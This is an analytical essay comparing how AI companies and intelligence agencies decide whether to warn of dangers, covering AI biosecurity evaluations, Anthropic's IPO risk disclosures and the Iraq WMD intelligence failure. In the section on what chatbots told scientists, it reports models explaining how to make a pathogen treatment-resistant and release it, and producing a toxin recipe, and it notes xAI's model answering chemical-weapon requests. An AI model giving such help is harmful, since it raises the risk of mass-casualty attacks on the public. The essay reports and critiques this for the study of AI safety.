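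Anthropic's old promise may have distorted its reporting. If crossing a threshold could force the company to stop training, its staff had a strong reason to conclude that a model had not quite crossed it. Without the promise, they can report a dangerous capability more freely, but the report has less effect on what the company does next.

Anthropic has still accepted some of the costs. In October 2026 Amodei answered a critic by listing expensive decisions the company had made, including very aggressive filtering of biology questions and a delay to its Mythos model. In *Anthropic Versus Anthropic*, Mowshowitz agrees that these decisions cost the company a lot, but he thinks other considerations forced the company to make several of them.

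### Written warnings and lawsuits

Lawyers can give a company a reason not to write down its fears. In the United States, someone who sues a company for negligence generally has to show that the company could have foreseen the harm and failed to take reasonable care. An internal memo that says "this model could help a novice make a weapon" is good evidence that the harm was foreseeable.

A number can be worse for the company than a sentence. In 1947 the American judge Learned Hand proposed that a precaution is reasonable if its burden, B, is less than the probability of the harm, P, multiplied by the size of the loss, L:

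B < P × L

Suppose a better filter would cost $50 million and an attack would do $100 billion of damage. The filter is worth its cost if it would prevent an attack with more than a 0.05% chance of happening. If an employee has estimated the chance at 0.1%, the expected loss is $100 million, and the victims' lawyers can use the company's own figure to argue that it should have built the filter. If nobody wrote down an estimate, the lawyers have to hire experts to produce one, and the company can dispute it.

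But a company that stays silent about a danger also takes a legal risk. A maker can be liable for failing to warn of a danger it knew about, and often of one it should have known about. A company that avoids testing for an obvious danger may therefore look negligent for that reason alone. If it has published a warning, tested the model and installed filters, it can argue that it took reasonable care.

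Victims of an attack would also have to show that the model contributed to the harm, which is difficult if the attacker could have found the same information elsewhere. The company would argue that the attacker's crime, not its product, caused the deaths. Courts do not always accept that argument when the crime was foreseeable, and the memo could help show that it was.

These pressures encourage companies to say that they "cannot rule out" a danger, which warns the public without admitting that the danger is real. Readers cannot tell from the wording alone whether a scientist or a lawyer chose it.

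### What Anthropic told investors

A company that sells shares to the American public for the first time must file a document called an S-1, which describes its business and main risks. Investors who lose money can sue if the document contains an important false statement or leaves out an important fact that it needed, usually without having to prove that the company meant to deceive them. The threat of lawsuits encourages disclosure, but the company also wants a high price for its shares, which gives it a reason to make the risks sound manageable.

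Anthropic's S-1 became public on 26 October 2026. According to Mint's *Risks spelled out for Anthropic investors include blowback from runaway AI*, 93 of the filing's 335 pages describe risks. SpaceX, which competes with Anthropic through its own AI models, devoted 38 of more than 250 pages to risks.

Anthropic told investors that bad actors could use its models to help develop biological and chemical weapons, and that its safeguards could "fail to operate as intended", as NDTV's *Bioweapons, Blackmail, Risks To Humanity In Anthropic's Pre-IPO Warning* reports. After describing cyberattacks that had already taken place, the company added that misuse in biology "could result in even greater harm", according to Nolan. NDTV Profit's *Anthropic S-1 Confronts Doomsday* adds that Anthropic makes judgement calls about whether a model is safe to release, and cannot guarantee that it will correctly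 identify the capabilities it should restrict.

Anthropic also conceded that it might discover some abilities only after releasing a model. The New Republic's *Anthropic’s Customers Are Also Its Test Subjects* quotes the company as saying it might then need to "withdraw, retrain, or modify deployed models at significant expense". Investors have therefore been told that both caution and failing to detect an ability before release could cost the company money.

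These alarming-sounding statements come from a long list of risks. Jay Ritter, a finance professor who studies share offerings, told CBS News that companies commonly disclose such lists (*Anthropic's IPO filing lists 93 pages of risks*). Listing a risk takes little effort and helps to protect the company in court. A sentence saying that somebody could misuse a model for biological weapons gives the company much the same protection whether the yearly chance is one in ten or one in ten million, so a reader can learn very little from it about which is closer.

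Mowshowitz read Anthropic's IPO filing closely and concluded that the company was "downplaying the danger quite a lot", as well as its willingness to pay for safety, to sound like a normal company. Chakravorti (2026), in *Anthropic’s IPO filing spends 69,800 words on AI’s risks to investors*, complains instead that the company explains what could go wrong for shareholders but says little about the risks to everyone else.

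Anthropic's founders write in their letter to investors that preventing AI's wider harms is "to some degree in tension with the natural incentives of a for-profit company" (quoted in Turner, 2026, *Anthropic is not pitching Normal Technology*). This tension may grow once Anthropic's shares are trading. Straight Arrow News' *Going public puts Anthropic’s safety mission under new pressure* suggests that if OpenAI released a more powerful chatbot first, analysts might call Anthropic slow and too safe even if it had made the right decision. Morningstar's *Anthropic’s IPO will be huge—and risky* advises investors to watch whether stronger safeguards could delay products or limit what the company earns from its best models.

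### The GPT-4 trial

The way a company describes an uncertain result can also introduce bias. In January 2024, OpenAI published a trial of GPT-4 involving 50 biologists with doctorates and laboratory experience, and 50 students who had taken at least one university biology course. Half of each group used only the internet, and the other half also had GPT-4. The biologists with GPT-4 used a research version that did not refuse dangerous questions. Participants answered questions about the stages of making and using a biological weapon, and graders marked the answers out of 10.

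| Group | Average gain in accuracy with GPT-4 | Average gain in completeness with GPT-4 |
|---|---|---|
| Biologists | 0.88 points | 0.82 points |
| Students | 0.25 points | 0.41 points |

OpenAI reported that the differences were not statistically significant and concluded that GPT-4 provided "at most a mild uplift". By convention, a difference is significant if chance alone would produce one at least that large less than 5% of the time. OpenAI had measured many outcomes, and the more outcomes researchers measure, the more likely one is to pass this test by luck. With ten independent outcomes and no real effect, the chance of at least one false positive is 1 − 0.95¹⁰, or about 40%. Researchers therefore often lower the 5% threshold. The simplest method, the Bonferroni correction, divides it by the number of outcomes, which gives 0.5% for each of ten.

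The cognitive scientist Gary Marcus objected to OpenAI's statistical correction because the gain in overall accuracy would have been statistically significant without it. Corrections make sense when a false positive is the main worry, as when a drug company claims that a new medicine works. In a test for danger, missing a real effect may be much worse, and a correction makes that more likely.

The trial was also small. With about 25 biologists in each half, even the uncorrected test needed a difference of about 0.8 standard deviations, which most researchers would call large, to have an 80% chance of detecting it. Correcting for ten outcomes would raise that threshold to about one standard deviation. OpenAI's results were therefore compatible both with no uplift and with much more than mild uplift, so they did not justify the words "at most".

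OpenAI's wording was more reassuring than its data, but the company did say that the result was inconclusive and that the subject needed more research. It also published enough detail for Marcus to make his objection. GPT-4 is now far behind the best models, so the numbers are only of historical interest.

### Results without a danger mark

By 2025 the leading companies regularly published results from biological tests of their models, and most said the models were not yet dangerous. Zach Stein-Perlman, who runs AI Lab Watch, a website that tracks what AI companies do about safety, had reviewed their reports in June 2025. *AI companies have started saying safeguards are load-bearing* (Stein-Perlman, 2025) argues that the reports did not support the companies' claim.

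OpenAI wrote that its models were "on the cusp" of meaningfully helping novices create known biological threats. It gave its o3 model four tests of biological knowledge and troubleshooting. The model scored near the top of the scale on one and matched or clearly beat human experts on the other three. OpenAI did not explain why these scores left o3 below its "High" threshold, or what scores would have put it above.

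Google DeepMind reported Gemini 2.5 Pro's results on six multiple-choice tests but did not compare them with human results. It said the model did not yet "consistently or completely" help users through the most difficult stages. Stein-Perlman could not tell whether DeepMind believed the model was weaker than a human expert, or that it would be safe even if it was stronger.

Anthropic said that Opus 4 might be dangerous but that the smaller Sonnet 4 was not, and repeatedly noted that Sonnet was less capable. But a model can be less capable than Opus 4 and still be dangerous. Anthropic had said that an earlier Sonnet model scored so high on one biology test that the test could no longer rule out danger. It used the test again in its Claude 4 report without repeating that caveat. Meta and Amazon said that they had tested their models but published no results.

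Stein-Perlman thought that two of Anthropic's thresholds for individual tests were absurd. A threshold can be mathematically impossible to reach. Suppose a company decides that a model is dangerous only if volunteers who use it score five times as high as volunteers who do not. If the volunteers without it score 25%, even a perfect model could only raise the score to 100%, which is four times as high. The company would then never find the model dangerous, even if it reported every result accurately.

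His other complaint was weak elicitation. On a set of AI research tasks, one of Anthropic's models scored 0.21 when Anthropic tested it and 0.51 when the outside testers at METR did. Anthropic warned that the two scores were not directly comparable. On a similar test, DeepMind first reported a score of about 0.15 after giving the model one attempt at each task. The score rose to about 0.72 when DeepMind allowed several attempts.

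A model's score depends heavily on how many attempts it gets. A model that solves a task 20% of the time will solve it at least once in ten independent attempts 89% of the time. The 89% figure is more realistic for a programmer, who can run the code and see which version works. A novice trying to make a virus would find it much harder to tell which of ten answers was correct, so 20% may be closer to the truth in biology. Stein-Perlman said he had picked the worst examples he could find, and these two come from AI research tests. They show that elicitation can change a score enormously, but not how much too low the companies' biology scores were.

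He did not think better tests alone would solve the problem, because he doubted that companies let test results affect their decisions much. He asked the companies to publish the results, explain what they meant and say what would change their minds, which he thought should be easy.

### From safe models to safe filters

Within a few months, Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and xAI had changed their position. By late August 2025 all four said that their most powerful models might have dangerous biological capabilities and that safeguards kept the public safe. The change could reflect real progress, since new models such as GPT-5 had been released in the meantime. But the models that the companies had cleared just before the change already performed as well as experts on many tests.

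Four competitors acknowledged a possible danger from their models, although no law required them to say that the models had crossed a threshold. This counts against the view that companies always play the danger down. After such an admission, however, a company has to show that its safeguards work instead of showing that its model is harmless, and it can understate the danger there too.

Stein-Perlman found that OpenAI and especially Anthropic had published decent evidence that their filters were hard to get past, though not a complete argument for safety. DeepMind provided almost no information. xAI said its model refused nearly all harmful requests even without filters, but the model answered direct requests about making a chemical weapon. He acknowledged that xAI might have intended its safeguards to be narrow.

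He also doubted that the companies were secure enough against theft. If criminals steal a model and publish it, the filters no longer matter. xAI claimed that it could stop a motivated thief who was not working for a government. He considered this very implausible because even Google did not claim to be that secure. He thought DeepMind probably had the level of security it claimed, but that the level was too low.

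Stein-Perlman considers misuse by ordinary users a fairly small problem compared with stolen models or AI systems that act against their makers' wishes, so his criticism of the biological tests does not depend on believing that a chatbot-assisted attack is near. He was more worried that companies were already struggling with what he saw as the easier part of AI safety.

### What chatbots told the scientists

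In April 2026 The New York Times' *AI bots told scientists how to make biological weapons* described more than a dozen conversations with chatbots that scientists had shared with the newspaper. David Relman, a microbiologist at Stanford University, had tested a chatbot for an AI company before its release and was so shaken by its answers that he went for a walk. He said it explained how to make a notorious pathogen resistant to treatment and how to release it on a public transport system, and answered questions he had not thought to ask.

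A confidentiality agreement prevented him from naming the company. He said the company added some safeguards after his tests, but not enough. Readers cannot check whether he was right because they do not know which model he tested. The agreement may have had a good purpose, since details of the conversation could help an attacker, but naming the company would not have helped one.

Kevin Esvelt, a genetic engineer at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology who has advised both OpenAI and Anthropic, shared other conversations. In one, Google's Gemini ranked diseases of farm animals by the economic damage they could do. In another, Claude produced a recipe for a new toxin that would sterilise rodents, which Esvelt thought a biologist could easily adapt to people. Another scientist asked a Google research tool for instructions on making a virus that had once caused a pandemic, and received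 8,000 words. The scientist said the instructions contained mistakes but could still have helped someone significantly.

The companies replied that the conversations did not contain enough detail for someone to cause harm. Alexandra Sanderford, a safety leader at Anthropic, said there was "an enormous difference" between plausible text and what a person would need to act. OpenAI said one of its chatbot's answers would not meaningfully increase anyone's ability to do harm. Google said its biologists had judged Esvelt's conversations harmless and based on public information, but it also said its newest models would no longer answer the more serious questions, including the one about the virus.

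The newspaper showed the conversations to seven experts in virology and biosecurity. Moritz Hanke of Johns Hopkins University called some of the suggestions for spreading disease "remarkably creative and realistic". Jens Kuhn, who used to work in a high-security laboratory, thought the practical advice could help skilled biologists, because experienced attackers often find it harder to turn a virus into a weapon than to make it. Gustavo Palacios, a virologist at Mount Sinai in New York, was also worried about experienced people, but he doubted that an amateur could make a virus at all and compared the task to taking a Swiss watch apart and putting it back together.

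These experts were describing a different danger from the one the companies mostly denied. A recipe with gaps may be useless to a novice but valuable to a professional who can fill them. So a company that tests mainly whether its model helps novices can truthfully report little uplift even as the model becomes more useful to trained biologists.

The conversations are weaker evidence of uplift than a trial would be. Scientists who were looking for alarming answers chose which ones to share, and nobody compared the answers with what the same people could have found by searching. The questions also came from experts, who knew enough to ask good ones. The New York Times disclosed in the article that it is suing OpenAI for copyright infringement.

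The companies' replies have a similar weakness. Google cited its own experts' judgement, and none of the three companies is quoted as citing a published test. One case offers some outside evidence. Police in the Indian state of Gujarat arrested a doctor in August 2025 and accused him of trying to make the toxin ricin for an attack on behalf of the Islamic State group. An investigator told the newspaper that the doctor had asked ChatGPT and Google's AI-powered search for advice. OpenAI replied that, judging by public reports, he had sought information already online. If so, the model gave him little uplift, but OpenAI's reply does not establish whether the chatbot helped him find the information faster or understand it better.

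## What intelligence agencies gain and lose by warning

An intelligence agency sells no products, so a false alarm loses it no sales. It has more to fear from an attack that it did not predict. In RAND's *A Perilous Dialogue of Pessimists* (2004), James Dobbins, a former American assistant secretary of state, explained why this makes agencies lean towards alarm. He wrote this less than a year after the United States and Britain invaded Iraq over weapons of mass destruction (nuclear, chemical and biological weapons) that nobody could then find.

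Dobbins observed that governments held large inquiries after Pearl Harbor in 1941, the attacks of 11 September 2001 and several disasters in between. They rarely gave the same attention to exaggerated warnings, although Western agencies had issued many. He thought the warning about Iraq might be the first false one to receive the scrutiny that normally follows a missed threat. Analysts who expect an inquiry after a missed threat but not after a false alarm have a reason to stress the worst possibility.

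This is an experienced official's judgement; Dobbins did not count inquiries or estimates. Measuring it would be hard, because when an agency warns of an attack and none comes, the agency may have been wrong or its warning may have helped prevent the attack. The world learned the truth about Iraq only because an army occupied the country and searched it. Scholars have also paid more attention to misses. In *Why Intelligence Fails*, the political scientist Robert Jervis (2010) notes that most research concerns surprise attacks, because they are so traumatic, and that a wider search turns up many other errors. His earliest example is the Bible's account of the spies Moses sent into the land of Israel, who overestimated their enemies.

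Dobbins did not think gloomy analysts usually mislead governments. Leaders dislike hearing that their policies will fail, so they tend to play up the hopeful side. The argument between analysts and leaders usually produces a more balanced view than either would reach alone.

Nobody pushes back against agencies' warnings when leaders also want to stress the danger. Dobbins wrote that the conversation over Iraq was between "pessimists and greater pessimists". He thought the same had happened during the Cold War, when Western agencies exaggerated the Soviet Union's economic strength and political unity for decades while leaders needed public support for large defence budgets. That error did not start a war, because the United States planned to fight only if the Soviet Union attacked first. A government that plans to attack first needs much better evidence. Dobbins wanted agencies to answer for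 false warnings as well as for threats they missed.

### Budgets and standing

Agencies may also exaggerate a danger because their funding depends on it. Benjamin Friedman, a defence analyst, makes this argument in a chapter for the Cato Institute, a libertarian think tank that favours a smaller American military role abroad. He says the benefits of military spending go mainly to a few organisations, while the whole population shares the costs. A $1.5 billion programme costs 150 million taxpayers $10 each. Hardly anyone would study foreign missiles to save $10, but the organisation that runs the programme has a strong reason to defend it. The public also has to rely on that organisation and others like it for information about the threat.

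Friedman expects the most exaggeration from large organisations with a single clear mission, such as the US Air Force. He adds that an organisation will promote only threats that suit the work it already does, so a budget motive can also lead its officials to neglect a new danger that would force it to reorganise. He thinks the Central Intelligence Agency (CIA) has more reason to be accurate than the military's intelligence agencies, because accurate intelligence is its mission. Its analysts may still move towards the military's view because they find it persuasive, do not want to be isolated, or serve a president who listens to generals.

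Friedman supports his theory with examples but does not test it. A test could compare estimates from agencies that had money at stake with those from agencies that did not. A rough comparison from the Iraq case gives the theory little support. Air Force intelligence rejected the claim that Iraq was developing unmanned aircraft to deliver chemical and biological weapons, while most of the other agencies accepted it. But this was a single dispute, and the Air Force may have had little money at stake.

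The evidence that agencies compete for attention is more concrete. Richard Helms, who ran the CIA until 1973, called himself "the easiest man in Washington to fire" because he had no political, military or industrial supporters. An agency without such supporters depends on leaders wanting to hear from it. In 2001 a CIA analyst concluded that Iraq was buying aluminium tubes to enrich uranium for nuclear weapons. His superiors passed this conclusion to policymakers before other agencies could examine the tubes. Jervis explains that officials who wait for a full review risk a rival telling their boss first. Once the CIA had taken a position, it could not easily give it up, even though experts at the Department of Energy disagreed.

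### Why leaders want secret intelligence on their side

Leaders can ignore an intelligence estimate or leave it unread. Joshua Rovner (2008) argues in *Intelligence-Policy Relations and the Problem of Politicization* that they still sometimes risk a scandal by pressing analysts to change one, because they need it to persuade other people.

According to Rovner's model, leaders are likely to politicize intelligence when they have publicly committed themselves to a policy and at least one group with the power to wreck the policy or end their careers is sceptical. He calls such a group a "critical constituency", which might be the voters, the legislature, the leader's own party or a group that cares intensely about one issue. If an agency then disagrees, the leader looks irrational if they ignore it and weak if they change course. Persuading the agency to agree avoids both problems. A leader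 whose policy is popular or attracts little notice can tolerate the disagreement.

Secret intelligence is especially persuasive because people assume that agencies know more than anyone else and do not take political sides. A leader can publish part of the evidence and say that releasing the rest would endanger informants, a claim critics cannot disprove. British officials discussed this advantage while preparing a public dossier on Iraq in 2002. In an essay for the Foreign Policy Research Institute (FPRI), Rovner quotes Daniel Pruce, who worked in the prime minister's communications office. Pruce suggested issuing the dossier in the name of the Joint Intelligence Committee, which prepares British intelligence estimates, because this "makes it more interesting to the media".

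Leaders can use the authority of intelligence agencies to support a claim whether or not it is true. In 1962 Adlai Stevenson, the American ambassador to the United Nations, displayed aerial photographs at the UN showing that the Soviet Union was putting missiles in Cuba. In 2003 Secretary of State Colin Powell presented the case against Iraq at the UN with the head of the CIA sitting behind him, and almost all of it was wrong.

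Leaders can pressure analysts directly by demanding a different conclusion, rewarding those who comply and threatening those who refuse, or by putting compliant officials in charge. They can also apply pressure indirectly, through hints. Vincent Cannistraro, a former CIA official, describes policymakers who ask about the same subject repeatedly until analysts concentrate on it, "because you know that's what your political masters want to hear".

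Indirect pressure is hard to prove because nobody has to give an order. People can also easily suspect pressure where there is none, since leaders ought to question weak analysis. As Jervis points out, one analyst may feel pressured by a question that another considers reasonable.

Rovner's model would be wrong if leaders often pressed analysts without having made a public commitment or facing serious opposition. He tested it on the Johnson, Nixon and Ford administrations and on the American and British governments before the Iraq war. Domestic politics explained these cases better than how the agencies were organised or the personalities involved. But a handful of cases from two countries cannot show how common politicization is.

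### Leaders who want less alarm

Leaders need a threat to look serious when they want to start a war, and need the enemy to look weak when they claim to be winning one. President Lyndon Johnson complained that intelligence officers spoiled good policies, like a cow he had milked as a boy that swung her dirty tail through the full pail.

Johnson's administration first ignored intelligence on Vietnam and later politicized it, according to Rovner. Wilson Quarterly's *The Limits of Intelligence* says the CIA told Johnson that other countries would not fall to communism if South Vietnam did. This reassuring assessment was unwelcome because it weakened one of the main arguments for fighting. Rovner's model can explain why Johnson did not try to change the CIA's assessment at first. In early 1964 only 37% of Americans were paying more than fleeting attention to Vietnam, so he needed the agency's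 support less.

By 1967 the Vietnam War was unpopular, and the administration was telling the public it was making progress. CIA analysts thought the enemy had about 500,000 people, while the American military command wanted to keep the official estimate below 300,000. Commanders worried that journalists would take a higher figure as a sign of failure. In November the CIA accepted an estimate that left out part-time militia. Less than three months later, the enemy launched the Tet Offensive, a surprise attack on cities across South Vietnam.

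The commanders also had a military argument, since many of the militia were poorly armed and could not fight far from home. But their concern about the newspapers had nothing to do with how many enemies there were, and in this case the pressure made the threat look smaller.

Analysts can also play down a danger because they are attached to an earlier judgement. Jervis gives two examples in *Reports, politics, and intelligence failures* (2006). The CIA was so sure the Soviet Union was short of uranium that it missed signs of large-scale enrichment and expected the first Soviet atomic bomb much later than it came. In 1978 analysts assumed that the Shah of Iran would crush the protests against him if they became serious. When he did not, they took this as evidence that he was still in control, so almost nothing short of his fall could have proved them wrong.

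Western agencies also went years without knowing that the Soviet Union, and then Russia, was continuing a large biological weapons programme after signing a treaty that banned such weapons. An agency that tends towards alarm can still miss a programme that a state hides well.

### Iraq before 1991 and in 2002

Agencies made both kinds of error about Iraq. In the 1980s Western governments wanted good and profitable relations with the country. According to *War in Iraq* (Freedman, 2004), they regretted its use of chemical weapons against Iranians and Kurds but did not let this disturb the relationship. After the 1991 Gulf War, American agencies discovered that they had greatly underestimated Iraq's weapons programmes, partly because Iraq had deceived them. During the inspections that followed, people who suspected that Iraq had more than it admitted were seldom wrong. When the inspectors left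 in 1998, the agencies lost their best source of information.

Official assessments were fairly calm at first. Political scientist Daniel Nexon's *Politics, Intelligence, and Academic Analysis* (Duck of Minerva, 2012) quotes Paul Pillar, a former intelligence officer, as saying that the American agencies' 2001 review of worldwide threats did not mention possible Iraqi nuclear weapons or stocks of chemical or biological ones. In 2002 Democrats in Congress asked for a National Intelligence Estimate, which the agencies wrote in a hurry. The table shows what they concluded that October, drawing on Rovner's account for FPRI.

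| Weapons | Conclusion | Evidence |
|---|---|---|
| Chemical | Iraq was producing them and had 100 to 500 tons of chemical agents. No earlier estimate had gone above 100 tons. | The upper figure came from the size of Iraq's stock before the 1991 war. |
| Biological | Iraq had stocks of agents, including anthrax, and could make more in mobile plants. | The claim that Iraq could produce them without foreign help rested on one defector and one article in a scientific journal. |
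| Nuclear | Iraq had no nuclear weapon but could get one before 2010. | Iraq was buying aluminium tubes and other equipment, and analysts assumed that Saddam Hussein still wanted the bomb. |

The published versions sounded more certain. Three days after Congress received the estimate, the CIA released a public paper that omitted phrases such as "we judge" and showed little of the disagreement among agencies. The British dossier included a report that Iraq could use chemical weapons within 45 minutes of an order. The report concerned short-range battlefield weapons, which would mainly have been useful for defence, but Tony Blair, the prime minister, gave the impression that the weapons could reach the whole region.

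After the invasion of Iraq, American searchers found no stockpiles of banned weapons and no active programmes to make them. Their leader, David Kay, resigned in January 2004 and said, "we were all wrong".

### What the inquiries concluded

In an international poll described by Freedman, large majorities thought the two governments had lied rather than been misled by bad intelligence, although opinion in the United States and Britain was evenly split. The main official inquiries disagreed. The US Senate's intelligence committee and a British committee led by Lord Butler reported in July 2004, and a commission appointed by President George W. Bush followed in March 2005. According to Jervis, all three rejected political pressure as the main cause of the agencies' error.

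Three official inquiries into prewar intelligence on Iraq's weapons blamed poor analysis. The US Senate committee found that analysts had built new judgements on old ones without carrying the doubts forward. President Bush's commission criticised analysts for never considering that Saddam might have ended his weapons programmes. In Britain, Butler's committee concluded that the government's dossier should not have included the report that Iraq could deploy weapons within 45 minutes without stating which weapons it concerned. The committee also thought it odd that officials took so little interest when inspectors returned to Iraq in late 2002 and found nothing.

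Jervis accuses the inquiries of political bias and too much hindsight, but he agrees with them that political pressure probably does not explain what the agencies wrote about Iraq's weapons. His strongest argument is that the Bush administration also wanted the agencies to confirm that Saddam was working closely with al-Qaeda, and they refused despite repeated pressure from officials.

He adds that foreign agencies, including those of countries that opposed the war, also believed Iraq had active programmes. American analysts had reached some of their most alarming conclusions before the administration began to press its case. False reports about mobile biological laboratories, for example, started arriving in 2000, when Bill Clinton was still president. The State Department's analysts doubted that Iraq was rebuilding its nuclear programme, although they worked for one of the departments most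 involved in policy.

Nexon finds the comparison with al-Qaeda unconvincing. He argues that officials are more likely to resist pressure when they think they can win. Analysts may have resisted on al-Qaeda because they were confident, and yielded on weapons because they already suspected the worst. Jervis himself accepts that confident statements from leaders may sway analysts who are unsure.

Agreement among foreign agencies is weaker evidence than it seems, because agencies share reports and can repeat each other's mistakes. Jacques Chirac, the French president, warned that intelligence services "intoxicate each other".

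Other evidence suggests that pressure did have an effect. The FPRI essay says that estimates became much more ominous from the summer of 2002, when the two governments began trying to win over a doubtful public. No new information justified raising the upper figure for chemical agents to 500 tons. Rovner (2012) blames the flawed estimates on "a complete collapse in intelligence-policy relations". Carnegie Endowment's *Intelligence Failures* (2004) concludes more cautiously that the change in the October estimate "suggests, but does not prove" that policymakers had influenced the agencies.

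The Department of Energy's reasons for its position are disputed. Its experts did not believe that the aluminium tubes were for enriching uranium, yet the department agreed that Iraq was rebuilding its nuclear programme. Slate's *The Big Idea* quotes a former department analyst as saying that this position "made sense politically but not substantively". Jervis suggests a more innocent explanation. A technical fault had kept the department's analysts from receiving a CIA message that discredited reports that Iraq was seeking uranium in Africa, so they may have believed those reports.

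Everyone who investigated the case had interests of their own. The governments that set up the inquiries had something to lose from the findings. Slate criticizes Bush's commission for relying heavily on a CIA official whose job was to look into complaints of politicization. Jervis discloses that he chaired a CIA panel on declassifying documents and led a small team that studied the Iraq failure. Readers don't have to trust him, since they can check his arguments against the published record, but that record depends heavily on what analysts told investigators. An analyst might find it more embarrassing to admit giving in to pressure than making an honest mistake.

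### Bad sources and unexamined assumptions

After the discovery of Iraq's hidden programmes in 1991, analysts expected deception and were determined not to miss anything again, which made them likely to overestimate Iraq's weapons programmes. In 1998, a commission led by Donald Rumsfeld criticised them for assuming that countries could not adapt equipment bought for other purposes. This made them readier to believe that ordinary-looking tubes were meant for a nuclear programme. Analysts trying to correct an old mistake can therefore make the opposite one without any pressure from leaders.

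By 2002 analysts were treating Iraqi deception as a fact rather than a theory to test. When inspectors failed to find biological weapons plants, a CIA memo concluded that the failures "indicate they are well hidden". Suppose analysts are 80% sure that Iraq has such plants, and that a search would find signs of them half the time if they existed. A search that finds nothing should lower the probability to about 67%. If they assume that Iraq can hide everything, the probability stays at 80% however many searches fail.

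Before the Iraq war, American intelligence agencies had very few informants on Iraq's weapons. The most important one on biological weapons was an Iraqi defector code-named Curveball, who invented a story about mobile laboratories. German intelligence controlled access to him, and the only American who met him before the war doubted him. Analysts in Washington read American summaries of German summaries of what he had said. Intelligence officers also sometimes described the same unnamed informant differently in different reports, so analysts thought they had more informants than they did.

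Reports are stronger evidence when they come from separate sources. Suppose analysts think that Iraq is equally likely to have a programme or not, and that they are three times more likely to receive a certain kind of report if the programme exists than if it does not. One report raises the probability to 75%, and three independent reports raise it to about 96%. If all three come from the same person, the probability should stay at 75%. If that person made the story up, it should go back to 50%.

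Reports about different weapons also made one another more believable. Curveball's stories about biological weapons led analysts to raise their estimates of Iraq's chemical weapons, and evidence of a nuclear programme made his stories seem more plausible. This reasoning can be sound, because a government that breaks one ban may well break another. But here each report was weak, and the analysts did not make clear how much their confidence in one depended on the others.

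Most of all, the conclusion was plausible. Saddam had used chemical weapons, had hidden programmes before and was obstructing inspectors at the risk of an invasion. An analyst who suggested the truth in 2002 would have had trouble convincing anyone. Saddam seems to have given up his weapons while trying to keep Iran and his enemies at home guessing. Iraqi scientists would not account for some missing anthrax because they had dumped it near one of his palaces and feared his anger.

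### How far incentives explain the error

Jervis believes that even careful analysts would have concluded in 2002 that Iraq probably had active programmes and perhaps a small stock of chemical or biological weapons. The agencies' analysts should have been much less certain and should have explained that they were relying more on Iraq's past behaviour than on recent evidence. If he is right, better protection from political pressure would not have produced the correct answer. Past experience, bad sources and untested assumptions explain most of the basic mistake.

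Incentives explain more of the certainty in the estimates on Iraq. Analysts knew their superiors would attack any suggestion that Iraq's abilities were limited, and a cautious estimate would have been of little help to leaders who needed public support. Jervis accepts that this atmosphere discouraged criticism and encouraged analysts to drop their qualifications. Leaders then expressed even more certainty in speeches than the estimates contained. Jervis treats these exaggerations as evidence that the intelligence was not completely politicized, because leaders would not have needed to exaggerate if the agencies had given them everything they wanted.

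Incentives probably influenced analysts most in the last months before the war, when they had new reasons for doubt but did not revise their conclusions. Rovner argues that publishing the estimates had made them harder to revise, because revising them would have meant admitting error publicly. Jervis suspects that analysts stopped looking closely once they realised the war would happen anyway. When a CIA officer questioned the use of Curveball's claims in Powell's speech to the United Nations, his boss replied that the war would happen whatever Curveball had said, and that "the Powers That Be" probably did not care whether Curveball knew what he was talking about.

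## How the two sets of incentives compare

An intelligence agency and an AI company both have to decide whether to warn the public before they know that a danger is real. If James Dobbins is right, failing to warn of a real threat usually hurts an agency more than raising a false alarm, while the reverse is often true for an AI company. The two can therefore say opposite things in public even when they privately believe the same thing.

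### When it pays to warn

Suppose an organisation thinks the probability of a real threat is p. A false alarm would cost it F and a miss would cost it M, while being right costs it nothing. If it warns, it loses F only when the threat does not exist, so its expected cost is (1 − p) × F. If it stays silent, it loses M only when the threat does exist, so its expected cost is p × M. An organisation that cares only about its own losses warns when silence is the more expensive choice:

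p × M > (1 − p) × F

Adding p × F to both sides gives p × (F + M) > F, so the organisation warns when

p > F / (F + M)

The table applies this rule to four cases. All the numbers are invented, and only the ratio between F and M affects the answer.

| Invented case | Cost of a false alarm (F) | Expected cost of a miss (M) | Warns when the probability exceeds |
|---|---|---|---|
| Agency | 1 | 20 | 5% |
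| Company that would certainly take the blame for an attack | 5 | 20 | 20% |
| Company with a one-in-ten chance of taking the blame | 5 | 2 | 71% |
| The same company, if warning also brings it benefits | 1 | 2 | 33% |

The agency loses only 1 from a false alarm but 20 from a missed attack, so it warns when the probability of an attack reaches about 5%, or 1/(1 + 20). The company loses 5 from a false alarm because it has to delay a product. It would lose 20 if people traced an attack to its model, but the chance of that is only one in ten, so its expected loss from an attack is 2. It therefore stays silent until the probability reaches about 71%, or 5/(5 + 2). If warnings also bring publicity or friendlier regulation, and these reduce the net loss from a false alarm to 1, the threshold falls to 33%, or 1/(1 + 2).

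The company is reluctant to warn in large part because it might escape blame. If investigators could trace half of all attacks to the model that helped, instead of a tenth, the company's threshold for warning would also fall to 33%, even if it gained nothing from publicity. If the benefits of warning fully offset the harm a false alarm would do to the company, it would warn however small the danger, and the public could learn nothing from its warnings.

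The penalties an agency faces can also change. If a warning were as unwelcome as high counts of enemy forces were during the Vietnam War, and the agency's penalty for it in the table rose from 1 to 20, the agency would wait to warn until it was 50% sure of the threat.

The assumption that being right involves no loss fits agencies better than companies. A company that declares a model dangerous has to pay for filters and delays even if the danger is real. If it loses F whenever it warns, it warns only when p × M is greater than F. If F is 5 and M is 2, it would never warn, even if it were certain of the danger. Yet by August 2025, four leading companies had said that their best models might have dangerous biological capabilities. Either those companies lost less by warning than in this example, they expected to lose more from a miss, or their leaders cared about more than the company's losses.

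### The same belief, different statements

These incentives bias the decision to warn, even if they don't change what anyone believes. Suppose an intelligence agency and an AI company both put the probability of a biological threat at 40%. The agency warns, while the company warns only if it expects to benefit. If both published the 40% figure, readers would see that they agreed. But companies usually announce whether a model has crossed a safety threshold instead of giving a probability, and leaders quoting an intelligence estimate often leave the probability out.

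An honest agency that follows this rule will often be wrong. If it has 100 separate suspicions, each with a 10% chance of being right, it will warn about all of them, and about 90 of the threats will not exist. The total penalty for those false alarms is 90, compared with 200 for staying silent. The agency's poor record would be evidence of exaggeration only if its analysts had described a 10% chance as a near certainty. A company that waits until it is 71% sure before warning will instead miss real threats. If it releases 100 models that each have a 50% chance of being dangerous, it will warn about none of them, and about 50 will be dangerous.

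Readers can also apply the rule in reverse, using an organization's threshold for warning to interpret its warnings and its silence. If an agency warns at 5%, its silence is reassuring, but its warnings mean little without a probability attached. A warning from a company that waits for 71% is strong evidence of a threat, but the company's silence is very weak evidence of safety. This is why people who disagree about whether AI companies profit from alarm draw different conclusions from the same system card.

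In practice, people who spend a month arguing for a release may also come to believe their own case.

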